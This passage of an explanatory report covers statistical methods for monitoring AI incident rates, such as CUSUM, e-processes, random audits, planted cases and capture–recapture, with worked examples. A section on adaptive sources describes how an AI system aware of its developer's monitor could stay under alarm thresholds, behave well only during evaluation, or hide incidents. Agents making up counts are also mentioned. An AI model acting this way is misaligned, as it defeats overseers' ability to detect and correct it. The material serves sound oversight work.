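Over the seven weeks above there were 26 incidents, compared with 14 expected, which gives a statistic of 4.1. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to set the threshold. An analyst simulates many histories with no added risk, records the highest value of the statistic in each, and chooses a threshold that only a share α of the histories exceed. This limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole series, but the analyst has to know the baseline and plan the number of tests in advance.

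The method has a fairly good record. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a retrospective trial on about eight million insured people, in which MaxSPRT found the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two control drugs. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* dates rapid cycle analysis, the Datalink's frequent testing programme, to the early 2000s. More recently, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied MaxSPRT to monthly data.

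### Betting against an acceptable rate

Statisticians have recently reworked these tests as bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the incident rate is too high, at odds that give no expected profit if the rate is acceptable. The gambler's wealth is a measure of the evidence against that assumption, and statisticians call it an e-process. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm:

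P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A gambler who starts with $1 and plans to stop at $20 still can't expect to finish with more than $1 on average. The chance of reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the laboratory checks, so nobody has to plan the number of tests in advance.

The exponential of the SPRT's running total is an e-process. On the counts above, $1 shrinks to 15 cents by week 2 and grows to $56 by week 7, passing the $20 threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. That limit holds for any rate up to two a week, even one that varies, as long as each week's count is Poisson given what came before.

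The same reasoning applies within a single session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes E-valuator, a method in which software scores an agent's work after each step. The method divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failing session by the probability of seeing them in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. At most a fraction α of successful sessions then raise a false alarm, however many steps they have.

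Tests with a permanent guarantee against false alarms can be slow to detect a rise that follows a long quiet period. Suppose the rate stays at two incidents a week for a year and then doubles. The gambler's logarithmic wealth falls by about 0.61 in an average week at the original rate and rises by about 0.77 in an average week at the doubled rate. It is about −32 at the end of the year, and it then takes around 45 weeks to reach the $20 threshold. A more cautious gambler would lose less. MaxSPRT has the same problem to a lesser degree. With an illustrative threshold of 4, it would need about 18 weeks, because the quiet year dilutes the later excess. These tests are therefore best suited to a new product or model whose rate may have been too high from the start.

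### Has the rate changed, and when?

For a rate that may change at any time, the standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It uses the same weekly increments as the SPRT but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + x × ln 2 − 2)

A quiet year then leaves the total near zero instead of at −32. In effect, the laboratory restarts the test each time the evidence favours the normal rate.

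Quickest change detection, the branch of statistics that studies such methods, measures false alarms by the mean time to false alarm. This is how long a monitor runs on average before it raises an alert although nothing has changed. A threshold of ln 200, or about 5.3, guarantees a mean of at least 200 weeks. This is what happens with the seven weekly counts:

| Week | Incidents | Increment | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
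|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.31 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.47 | 1.55 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.77 | 2.32 | 26 |
| 6 | 6 | +2.16 | 4.48 | 233 |
| 7 | 5 | +1.47 | 5.94 | 1,015 |

The CUSUM crosses 5.3 in week 7 and raises the alarm, although no week had the seven incidents that the simple rule requires. It also estimates when the rate changed. Its total was last at zero in week 2, so the rise probably began in week 3, and investigators can start by checking what the laboratory released that week.

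The last column uses a method that grew out of work by Albert Shiryaev in the 1960s. Shiryaev's own procedure starts from a prior probability that the change happens in any given week and calculates the probability that it has happened by now. If the laboratory raises the alarm when this probability reaches 95%, the chance that the alarm is false is at most 5%. But few laboratories know how often their incident rates change. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is what remains when the prior probability shrinks towards zero:

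new value = (1 + old value) × likelihood ratio for this week

The likelihood ratio here is 2ˣ × e⁻². The result is the sum of the evidence for every possible starting week, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the strongest. An alarm threshold of 200 again guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 200 weeks, and in this example the alarm comes in week 6. The CUSUM is slower partly because its threshold is stricter in practice. The largest term in a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the sum.

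*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the two standard measures of detection delay, the time from a real change to the alert. Gary Lorden's criterion is the average delay for the worst possible time of change and the worst possible history before it, such as one that leaves the CUSUM at zero. Moshe Pollak's criterion also uses the worst time of change, but averages over all the histories that haven't yet raised an alarm. For a given mean time to false alarm, CUSUM has the smallest possible delay by Lorden's criterion if the incident rates before and after the change are known and the observations are independent. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure comes close to the best possible delay when false alarms are very rare.

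| Procedure | When it raises an alarm | Guarantee | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | Log-likelihood ratio reaches the upper limit | Chances of the two errors are about α and β | Both rates, independent data |
| MaxSPRT | The same ratio, using the best-fitting rate, exceeds a simulated threshold | Chance of a false alarm in the planned series is at most α | Baseline, number of tests |
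| E-process | Wealth reaches 1/α | Chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α | Bets placed before each result, at fair odds |
| CUSUM | Total reaches ln γ | Mean time to false alarm is at least γ | Both rates, independent data |
| Shiryaev | Probability of a change reaches 1 − α | Chance that the alarm is false is at most α | Both rates, independent data, prior for the time of change |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Value reaches γ | Mean time to false alarm is at least γ | Both rates, independent data |

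### How long the alarm takes

The delay depends on the threshold and on how much evidence each week provides. The average weekly evidence after a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a rise from two incidents a week to four, it is 4 × ln 2 − 2, or 0.77. Lorden's approximation is

delay ≈ ln γ / divergence

where γ is the mean time to false alarm. With γ at 200 weeks, this gives 5.3/0.77, or about seven weeks. For a rise only to three a week, the divergence is 3 × ln 1.5 − 1, or 0.22, and the delay is about 24 weeks. Half the increase takes more than three times as long to detect.

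The second figure assumes a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to three incidents a week. The CUSUM above is designed for a rise to four. When the true rate is three, its total grows by only 0.08 a week on average, so it depends mostly on chance runs of high counts to raise an alert. When the true rate is below about 2.9, its total tends to fall.

Lorden's formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) discusses finer approximations, which become exact as the change gets smaller. In the example, these approximations give a delay of 5.6 weeks and a mean time to false alarm of 316 weeks, though they ignore how far the total overshoots the threshold. For planning, a delay of about seven weeks and a mean time to false alarm of at least 200 weeks are close enough.

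False alarms come at irregular intervals, so even if the true mean interval is 200 weeks, the chance of one within the first year is about 23%. The unit of time also matters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find where a model's answer starts to go wrong, and measures the mean time between false alarms in accurate tokens (words or parts of words). It joins many error-free answers so that the length of a single answer doesn't limit the figure.

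### Many streams and one budget

False alarms can add up because a laboratory would probably monitor many counts. Suppose it has 500 streams, one for each combination of 20 kinds of event and 25 products. Most would count minor events that software can identify by itself, such as blocked deletions. If each stream has a mean time to false alarm of 200 weeks, the laboratory gets 2.5 false alarms a week on average. If each takes as much work to resolve as 20 ordinary session investigations, false alarms use up 50 of the laboratory's 200 investigations each week.

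To limit the laboratory to F false alarms a week across m similar streams, each stream needs a threshold of

ln(m / F)

For one false alarm a week, this is ln 500, or about 6.2, and the delay in detecting a doubled rate rises from about seven weeks to about eight. The laboratory avoids 30 investigations a week, but each real doubling produces two or three more incidents before anyone notices. This looks worthwhile unless the incidents are serious or real rises are frequent.

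Each halving of the number of false alarms adds about 0.9 weeks to the delay in detecting a doubled rate, and about 3.2 weeks for a rise from two to three, so small rises are slow to detect when there are many streams. An even stricter laboratory might allow one false alarm every 200 weeks across all streams. Each stream would then need a mean of 100,000 weeks between false alarms, and the delay for a doubling would be about 15 weeks. Dividing the allowed false alarms among the streams is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the tests.

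Pooling the streams would avoid the correction but hide problems in individual streams. If each of the 500 streams averages two events a week, the total averages 1,000 and varies by about 32 from week to week. By Lorden's formula, a doubling in one stream, which adds only two events a week to the total, would take about 50 years to detect. Li found the same effect in an experiment on graded answers. A monitor that pooled all the topics never raised an alarm for a mild decline in one topic, while a monitor that tested each topic separately detected it with the same number of expensive checks.

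Pooling works much better when a problem affects many streams. If every stream rises by 10%, from 2 to 2.2 events a week, the weekly total rises from 1,000 to 1,100 and a pooled CUSUM detects the change within a week or two. A CUSUM on a single stream would need about ten years. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) describes three regimes that depend on the fraction of streams that change, and Lorden's formula applies when that fraction is smallest. A laboratory could sensibly run both pooled and single-stream monitors, since a flaw in a new model may affect every product, while a flaw in one product's settings affects only that product.

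Another option is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) belongs to a body of research that includes methods for doing this. Limiting this rate is closer to what a busy team cares about, because it allows more false alarms in a period when there are also more real changes.

### When the baseline is uncertain

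All these calculations assume that the normal rate is exactly two incidents a week. If a laboratory estimated that rate from ten weeks of data, the standard error would be about 0.45, so the true rate could easily be 2.5. At that rate, the approximation that Ramtin and colleagues use gives the CUSUM a mean time to false alarm of about 50 weeks, down from about 316.

Clusters of incidents can make false alarms even more frequent. Suppose incidents always come in pairs, with one pair a week on average, because a single faulty instruction affects two sessions. The baseline is still two incidents a week, but the mean time to false alarm is only about 34 weeks. Counting each cluster as one incident would fix this, if staff can recognise the clusters. Items in a stream of AI output also often depend on earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking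 for a change in this dependence, and adds that fixed baselines may not suit systems of agents that learn or drift.

The Poisson MaxSPRT, used in vaccine monitoring, treats the baseline as known without error, as Silva and Maro (2026) note in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. The conditional MaxSPRT allows for uncertainty in the baseline, and statisticians prefer it when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group under surveillance.

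Silva and Maro mainly study counts that change after the test. In their example, all four adverse events fall in the four weeks after vaccination, when chance would put only a third of events there. The probability of this is 1.2%, low enough for an alarm. If one event turns out to belong to a later period, the probability of a result at least that extreme rises to 11%. A laboratory would have a similar problem if its investigators later reclassified some incidents as harmless. Silva and Maro propose choosing thresholds in advance that keep the error rate within bounds for up to a stated number of corrections.

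The historical rate may also be the wrong comparison. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's staff tested their method on an older whooping cough vaccine, the vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier trials. They found strong trends in the recorded seizure rates, probably because data collection had improved. Anthropic's count of banned accounts could be distorted in the same way. A laboratory can at least adjust for growth in use. If weekly sessions rise from one million to two million, the expected count should double.

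Schuemie and colleagues measured this kind of error for a swine flu vaccine, using 93 medical outcomes that the vaccine almost certainly didn't cause, such as a bruised toe. Comparisons with the previous year's rates often produced large errors, usually toward false alarms, while comparisons of the same people at different times were nearly unbiased. In their data, correcting for such errors made more difference than correcting for repeated tests. A laboratory could similarly run its charts on counts that a new release shouldn't affect. If those charts also raise alarms, the baseline is probably wrong.

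If a language model does the monitoring, an update to that model can change the count too. Li therefore has the monitor regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Because the examples stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the monitor. A second e-process watches these scores, and if it raises an alarm before the main e-process does, or soon after, the procedure attributes the change to the monitor. The procedure correctly identified a switch to a different version of the monitor in all 60 trials. When Li gave the monitor stricter instructions, which also disturbed the main measure, the procedure was right in 110 of 120 trials.

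New releases of the monitored system raise a similar problem. Dubey and Huo (2026) point out in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* that if a company gives each of 100 releases its own safety certificate with a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. They instead divide a single error budget among all the releases and run one e-process across them without resetting it. They tested this on a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers and "misses" when the set doesn't include the correct one. With a total error budget of 5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 simulated runs with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

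The certificates are loose, however. For a service meant to miss 10% of the time, 100 fresh test questions are enough to guarantee only that the true miss rate is below 17.5%. When Dubey and Huo set the threshold for a new model using the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, which a monitor that allows 17.5% isn't designed to detect.

### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

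Some changes don't need an investigation. If younger patients start using a medical AI system, its inputs change but its predictions may be as good as ever. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed to ignore such changes. It ranks each new prediction error against earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler betting on the ranks can't expect to profit. When the mix of inputs shifts, the monitor reweights the earlier cases to match the new mix and raises an alarm only if the errors are still unusual.

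In a test on medical spending data, the standard version of this method raised an alarm after a harmless shift, but WATCH didn't. Across three datasets with harmful shifts, WATCH took an average of about 115 to 190 observations to raise an alarm, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An earlier method with the same false-alarm limit took about 475 to 810. WATCH took about 100 to 160 when it was combined with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and set to run for an average of at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm.

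These were small prediction models working on tables and images, and the monitor received the correct answer after every prediction, which rarely happens when laboratories monitor agents. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their general theorem by adding a missing condition, that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The version of the method used in the experiments satisfies this condition. Incidents that come in bursts would violate it, because a recent incident makes another more likely.

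WATCH needs a measure of error chosen in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can change what it measures as it runs. Before each new item, the monitor bets on a feature predicted to be more common since the change. The return on the bet depends on how strongly the new item shows that feature, compared with the average in a calibration set from before the change. A language model can generate the features in ordinary words, so an alarm gives investigators a possible explanation.

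On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes medical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed monitors with the same false alarm rate. The guarantee is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large, although sets of 30 items worked well in the experiments. The software must choose its features without looking at the calibration set. Otherwise it could pick features that happen to be rare there and win bets when nothing has changed.

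### When the size of the rise is unknown

A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the incident rate may be slow to notice a smaller rise. The usual solution is a mixture, which averages statistics designed for several possible rates. Shin and colleagues show how to do this for a broad class of monitors they call e-detectors. As long as nothing has changed, the expected value of an e-detector when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of observations. If the alarm is set to go off when the statistic reaches 200, the mean time to a false alarm is therefore at least 200 observations. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so mixing them keeps this guarantee.

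In the worked example, suppose the laboratory averages two Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, one designed for a rise to four and one for a rise to three. The average is about 161 in week 6 and 632 in week 7, so covering both possibilities delays the alarm by one week, from week 6 to week 7. Averaging more statistics covers more possibilities but delays the alarm slightly more. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number of statistics required depends on the threshold and on the gap between the normal and abnormal rates.

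E-detectors also work without a Poisson model or independent data. Shin and colleagues applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers' scores, assuming only that no game ends with a margin of more than 80 points. They set it to detect a change in the team's average margin from below −1 to above +1, with a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 games. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

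### Can an adaptive source stay below the threshold?

An attacker who knows the threshold can cause harm slowly enough to avoid an alarm, and so could an AI system that understood how its developer monitors it. CUSUM's detection delay normally grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm. Ramtin and colleagues showed that the delay grows in direct proportion to that time if the source of the harm makes its effect smaller as the threshold gets stricter. The monitor then takes about as long to catch a real problem as to raise a false alarm.

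But a source that avoids detection in this way must also do less harm each week. In the running example, with a mean time to false alarm of 200 weeks, a source that added 0.14 incidents a week could go unnoticed for about 90 weeks, by Ramtin and colleagues' formula, and would cause about 13 extra incidents in that time. A source that doubled the rate would cause about 14 in the seven weeks before its alarm. As the threshold gets stricter, adding incidents slowly causes more harm relative to a sudden doubling, because the slow source's undetected total grows with the square root of the mean time to false alarm, while the total from a doubling grows only with the logarithm of that time.

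The calculation assumes a CUSUM designed for exactly the rise that the source chooses, which no laboratory could arrange. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, a different author from the one who tested the drift detectors, proves a bound without that assumption. The monitor uses a mixture of possible rates, and the operator permanently shuts down the system at the first alarm. Whatever the source does, even if it can see the monitor's current total, the number of harmful events above the expected level is at most about

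√(½ × H × (ln(H/α) + (1 − p)/(4p))) + 1

where H is the number of tasks, p the normal rate per task and α the permitted chance of a false alarm. The extra harm therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. With a monitor designed for a single rate, it can grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

Singh also tested the idea in simulated office tasks, with an attacker who knew the monitor's rule. Runs of 24 tasks averaged 12 security violations without monitoring, 4.7 with a single-rate monitor, and 3.8 with the mixture. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without attacks. Part of the improvement came from stopping runs early, since the average run under the mixture lasted 12 tasks.

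The bound is much more useful for common events than for rare ones. If an event normally happens in a fifth of 10,000 tasks and α is 5%, the bound allows at most about 260 events beyond the expected 2,000. For a million sessions at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it allows more than 110,000 beyond the expected ten. The monitor might allow far fewer, but the bound doesn't prove that it does. Limiting the number of events also doesn't help much if a single one could be catastrophic.

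An adaptive source could also wait until an evaluation ends before misbehaving. Singh proves that if a system behaves normally throughout an evaluation, no statistical test in the evaluation can rule out later misbehavior. Monitoring therefore has to continue for as long as the system is in use. It also has to detect the harm. If a source hides its incidents from the monitor, the count doesn't change, so no threshold on it will reveal them.

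## Auditing what was not flagged: unknown base rates and the cost of looking

Investigators have to read unflagged sessions to find harm that leaves no trace in scores or counts. Almost all of these sessions are harmless, so the work is slow and investigators mostly find nothing. But a laboratory that never does this work can't learn how many precursors it has or what share its monitor catches.

### What alerts can't reveal

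At the stricter threshold in the running example, staff investigate 196 alerts a week and find six precursors. That number is, on average, the total number of precursors multiplied by the monitor's sensitivity. Ten precursors at 60% sensitivity give six, and so do 600 precursors at 1% sensitivity. Staff cannot tell these cases apart by investigating more of the same alerts.

Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients with a positive test get a definitive examination. They call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients who have a scan. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those 40 have cancer.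 Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

The standard correction scales each group up to its full size:

sensitivity = (D₁/v₁) / (D₁/v₁ + D₀/v₀)

where D₁ and D₀ are the cases found among positive and negative tests, and v₁ and v₀ are the shares of each group that investigators checked. Here that is 50/0.75, or about 67 cancers with abnormal scans, and 5/0.1, or 50 cancers with normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 57%.

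Researchers have often missed this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The correction assumes that, within each group, being checked is unrelated to being ill. It also becomes unreliable when there are few false negatives. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test, and found that the corrected accuracy estimates were about as precise as those from a fully checked study of 100 people.

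The laboratory's position is much worse. Suppose it adds 200 random audits, meaning investigations of sessions chosen by chance from the 999,804 that raised no alert. Those sessions include four precursors, so the chance of finding even one is about 0.08%. The true sensitivity is 60%, but in nearly every week the formula will give 100%. In the rare week when an audit finds a precursor, the formula counts it as about 5,000 missed precursors and gives 0.12%.

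The bias can also arise when staff check both groups, but not in the same way. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. If a laboratory spends several hours of expert work on each alert but skims each audited case for ten minutes, it will miss precursors in the audited cases and conclude that its monitor catches nearly everything.

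A quiet queue is hard to interpret because it can mean either that there was nothing to find or that the monitor missed it. Suppose staff think a new model is equally likely to produce no precursors or ten a week. If it produces ten, they think there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't detect this kind at all and a 90% chance that it catches 60% of them. After one week with no finds, they should assign a probability of about 91% to the model producing no precursors and 9% to the monitor being unable to detect them. Even a hundred quiet weeks would barely change these figures, because silence is equally likely under both explanations. OpenAI's five months without a top-level alert are also consistent with both.

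### Random audits and the rule of three

Random audits can show how often the monitor misses incidents because they select sessions regardless of its output. They are also hard to evade, because a user or AI system that knows the alert threshold can stay below it but can't predict which sessions will be audited.

If a share p of sessions are precursors, the probability that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three: with 95% confidence, the rate is below about

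3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Audits without a find | Time at 200 a week | Upper bound on the rate | Precursors a week it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 week | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 10,400 | 1 year | 0.03% | about 290 |
| 300,000 | 29 years | 0.001% | 10 |

A laboratory that spends a whole week's budget on the audit therefore can't tell whether it has no precursors or 15,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 29 years. During that time the laboratory would investigate no alerts and would presumably replace its models many times. The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant and that investigators recognise every precursor they see. If they recognise half, all the bounds double.

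Audits work much better for common failures and are close to useless for the rarest and worst events. If an agent falsifies something in 1% of its sessions and the monitor never notices, 200 random audits have an 87% chance of including at least one case.

Sampling one model's outputs has similar limits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some requests, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more attempts. The paper uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a second, less safe model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. This can estimate how often a given request produces a harmful answer, provided the second model misbehaves in the same ways as the first. A laboratory would still need to know how often its users make that kind of request.

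### Sampling in proportion to suspicion

A laboratory can use the same idea on its own traffic by auditing suspicious sessions more often and giving each find less weight. If πᵢ is the probability of selecting session i, and yᵢ is 1 when the session proves to be a precursor and 0 when it doesn't, then

estimated number of precursors = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

with the sum taken over the audited sessions. A precursor found in a session with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 precursors. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as the laboratory knows every πᵢ and none is zero.

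In the running example, a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 10,000 sessions, including 9.9 of the ten precursors. Staff already investigate the 196 highest-scoring sessions, which leaves a band of about 9,800 that contains 3.9 of the four missed precursors. If staff audit 100 sessions a week from this band, they'll find about two precursors a year. Each counts as 98, because staff audit one in 98 of the band's sessions, so they would estimate 3.8 missed precursors a week, very close to the true four. If they spread the same 100 audits evenly over all the unflagged sessions, they would find one precursor about every 48 years.

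With only two finds, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 a week. The band also covers only precursors that the monitor scored fairly high. For the other 990,000 sessions, the laboratory must again rely on the rule of three. If it audited another 50 of those sessions a week for a year and found no precursors, it could rule out only a rate above about 1,100 missed precursors a week.

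Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that no item has a zero chance. In three policy areas, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one selected by views alone.

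Weighting more heavily by the score helps only up to a point. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and weighting by its square made it about 15% narrower again. Weighting by the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because an occasional low-scoring violation then counted as a very large number of violations. When they made the score much worse at separating violations from harmless items, the estimate stayed correct on average but its interval widened by 63%.

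Mistakes by reviewers are a greater danger than a bad score. If reviewers recognise a share r of real violations and wrongly condemn a share f of harmless items, a true rate θ appears as

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

If 0.1% of items are true violations and reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about half of the apparent violations are false. At the running example's much lower base rate, nearly all of them would be false, as with the monitor's alerts. The standard correction is (measured rate − f) / (r − f), where f is the reviewers' false positive rate and r is the share of true violations they catch. It helps only if the laboratory knows f to within a small fraction of 1 in 100,000. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat any sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have rechecked the items that contributed most to it.

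Pinterest can do all this because a language model does most of the reviewing, at 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. With 50,000 items a day, Pinterest can detect a 6% change from one week to the next, which would be impossible with 200 investigations.

### Planting known cases

If the laboratory can't find enough real precursors to measure its monitor's sensitivity, staff can write or stage sessions in which an agent misbehaves, mix them into ordinary traffic, and count how many raise an alert. If the monitor flags 30 out of 50, its sensitivity on these cases is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 74%. Dividing the six real precursors found each week by 60% gives an estimated total of ten a week.

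These tests take no investigator time, because software can check whether a planted session raised an alert and remove it before anyone investigates. If the laboratory also wants to test its investigators, it has to leave some planted cases in the queue without telling them, and each case then uses up an investigation.

The method assumes that the monitor catches real precursors as often as planted ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers developed monitors on failures they had injected, then ran 30 episodes without injections, 11 of which failed on their own. In seven, the agent stopped without finishing; in three, it made up a count; and in one, it mixed retrieved information with unsupported claims. The monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Across all 11 failures, they ranked episodes no better than chance,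 with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42, and they raised false alarms on 36% of the healthy episodes.

Eleven failures are too few for precise conclusions, and the researchers had set the models to produce unusually random output. But judging these monitors by injected failures alone would have badly misled a laboratory. The simplest fix in the study, a five-line check on whether the agent had completed the task, caught all seven unfinished episodes with no false alarms, and nobody would have known to write it without looking at natural failures.

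Past incidents make more realistic test cases, but there are few of them. In the sweep of old transcripts described earlier, Anthropic's software found all four incidents that the company already knew about. That result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones.

### Two monitors and the cases both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and fishing again. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts how software engineers borrowed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have read the same code. A laboratory could use two monitors in place of the two catches to estimate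 how many incidents both missed.

If the first monitor leads to n₁ confirmed precursors, the second to n₂, and m are in both sets, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

and the Chapman version, which is less biased when numbers are small, is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose one monitor finds six precursors in a week's traffic and the other finds five, with three found by both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 10, and the Chapman estimate is 9.5. The monitors found eight different precursors between them, so about two remain undetected. Checking both sets of alerts takes nearly 400 investigations, or two weeks' work.

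The formulas assume that the monitors are independent, meaning that a precursor missed by one is no harder for the other to detect. This is unlikely if both are language models reading the same transcript. If all five of the second monitor's finds were also among the first monitor's six, both formulas would give a total of six, and the laboratory would conclude that it had found every precursor. Precursors that neither monitor can detect do not affect the counts or the estimate. Monitors are closer to independent if they use different evidence, such as when one reads the transcript and the other tracks changes on the servers.

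Mistaken finds cause the opposite error. In wildlife surveys, a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which makes the population look too large. *Not Used Elsewhere* shows that if one list is complete and correct, but only half of the items on the other are real, the estimate is twice the true number.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture–recapture to AI agent actions that are missing from the logs, which no transcript monitor can catch. It sets out six conditions for using the method with incomplete logs, and its tests use only synthetic data. For a working laboratory, capture–recapture is most useful as a warning. If the precursors flagged by two different monitors overlap very little, many others probably escape both. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that few precursors escape.

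### How many investigations should go to audits?

Tax authorities have faced this question for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and audits suspicious returns to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used records of the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. For each year of records, the software chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and estimated the average underpayment.

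| How the software chose returns | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| As above, with a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same returns, estimate from the random tenth only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| In proportion to risk, with inverse-probability weights | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
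| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The first four amounts are too close to tell apart statistically, so choosing a tenth of the audits at random cost little or nothing, and it cut the error in the estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%. Sampling in proportion to risk removed nearly all the systematic error, though any single year's estimate could still be far off. Henderson and colleagues consider a method unacceptable for many public purposes if it doesn't guarantee unbiased estimates.

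Those results don't carry over directly to AI incidents, because underpaid tax is far more common than incident precursors. Nearly half of the randomly chosen returns led to a correction of $200 or more, while a random audit in the running example finds a precursor once in 100,000 tries.

Suppose the laboratory moves 20 of its 200 weekly investigations from alerts to random audits, dropping the alerts with the lowest scores. Each dropped alert has between a 0.37% and a 3% chance of being a precursor, judging by the averages on either side of the threshold. The laboratory would give up between 0.07 and 0.6 precursors a week, worth about $37,000 to $300,000 at the earlier figure of $500,000 each. In return, it would find an unflagged failure that affects 1% of sessions after about five weeks on average, one that affects 0.1% after about a year, and one of its ten precursors after 96 years.

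Twenty random audits a week therefore guard against a large, unexpected gap in the monitoring. They are probably worth the effort for a laboratory that often releases new models, since each release could open such a gap. It makes sense to do more just after a release and fewer later. More than 20 is hard to justify for rare events, because even 200 would leave the base rate unknown. Planted cases and audits just below the threshold give more information for the same effort.

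Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong, an objection critics have raised to the IRS's random audits of taxpayers. A laboratory that reads random sessions will mostly read the private work of ordinary customers.

An audit can get far below 1 in 1,000 if software does most of the work. Suppose a second AI monitor reads 300,000 random sessions that the first one passed, and flags 0.02% of the harmless ones, which leaves staff 60 sessions to check. If none is a precursor, the upper bound on the precursor rate is 1 in 100,000 divided by the second monitor's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 60%, the bound is about 1 in 60,000. But the calculation should use the second monitor's sensitivity to cases that the first one missed. If that is only 5%, the bound is 1 in 5,000, or 200 precursors a week.

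### Detecting a change when every observation costs an investigation

The CUSUM charts described earlier are suited to incidents that software can count without taking up investigators' time. Some failures can be detected only by an investigator, so the laboratory has to decide when to look for them as well as when to raise the alarm.

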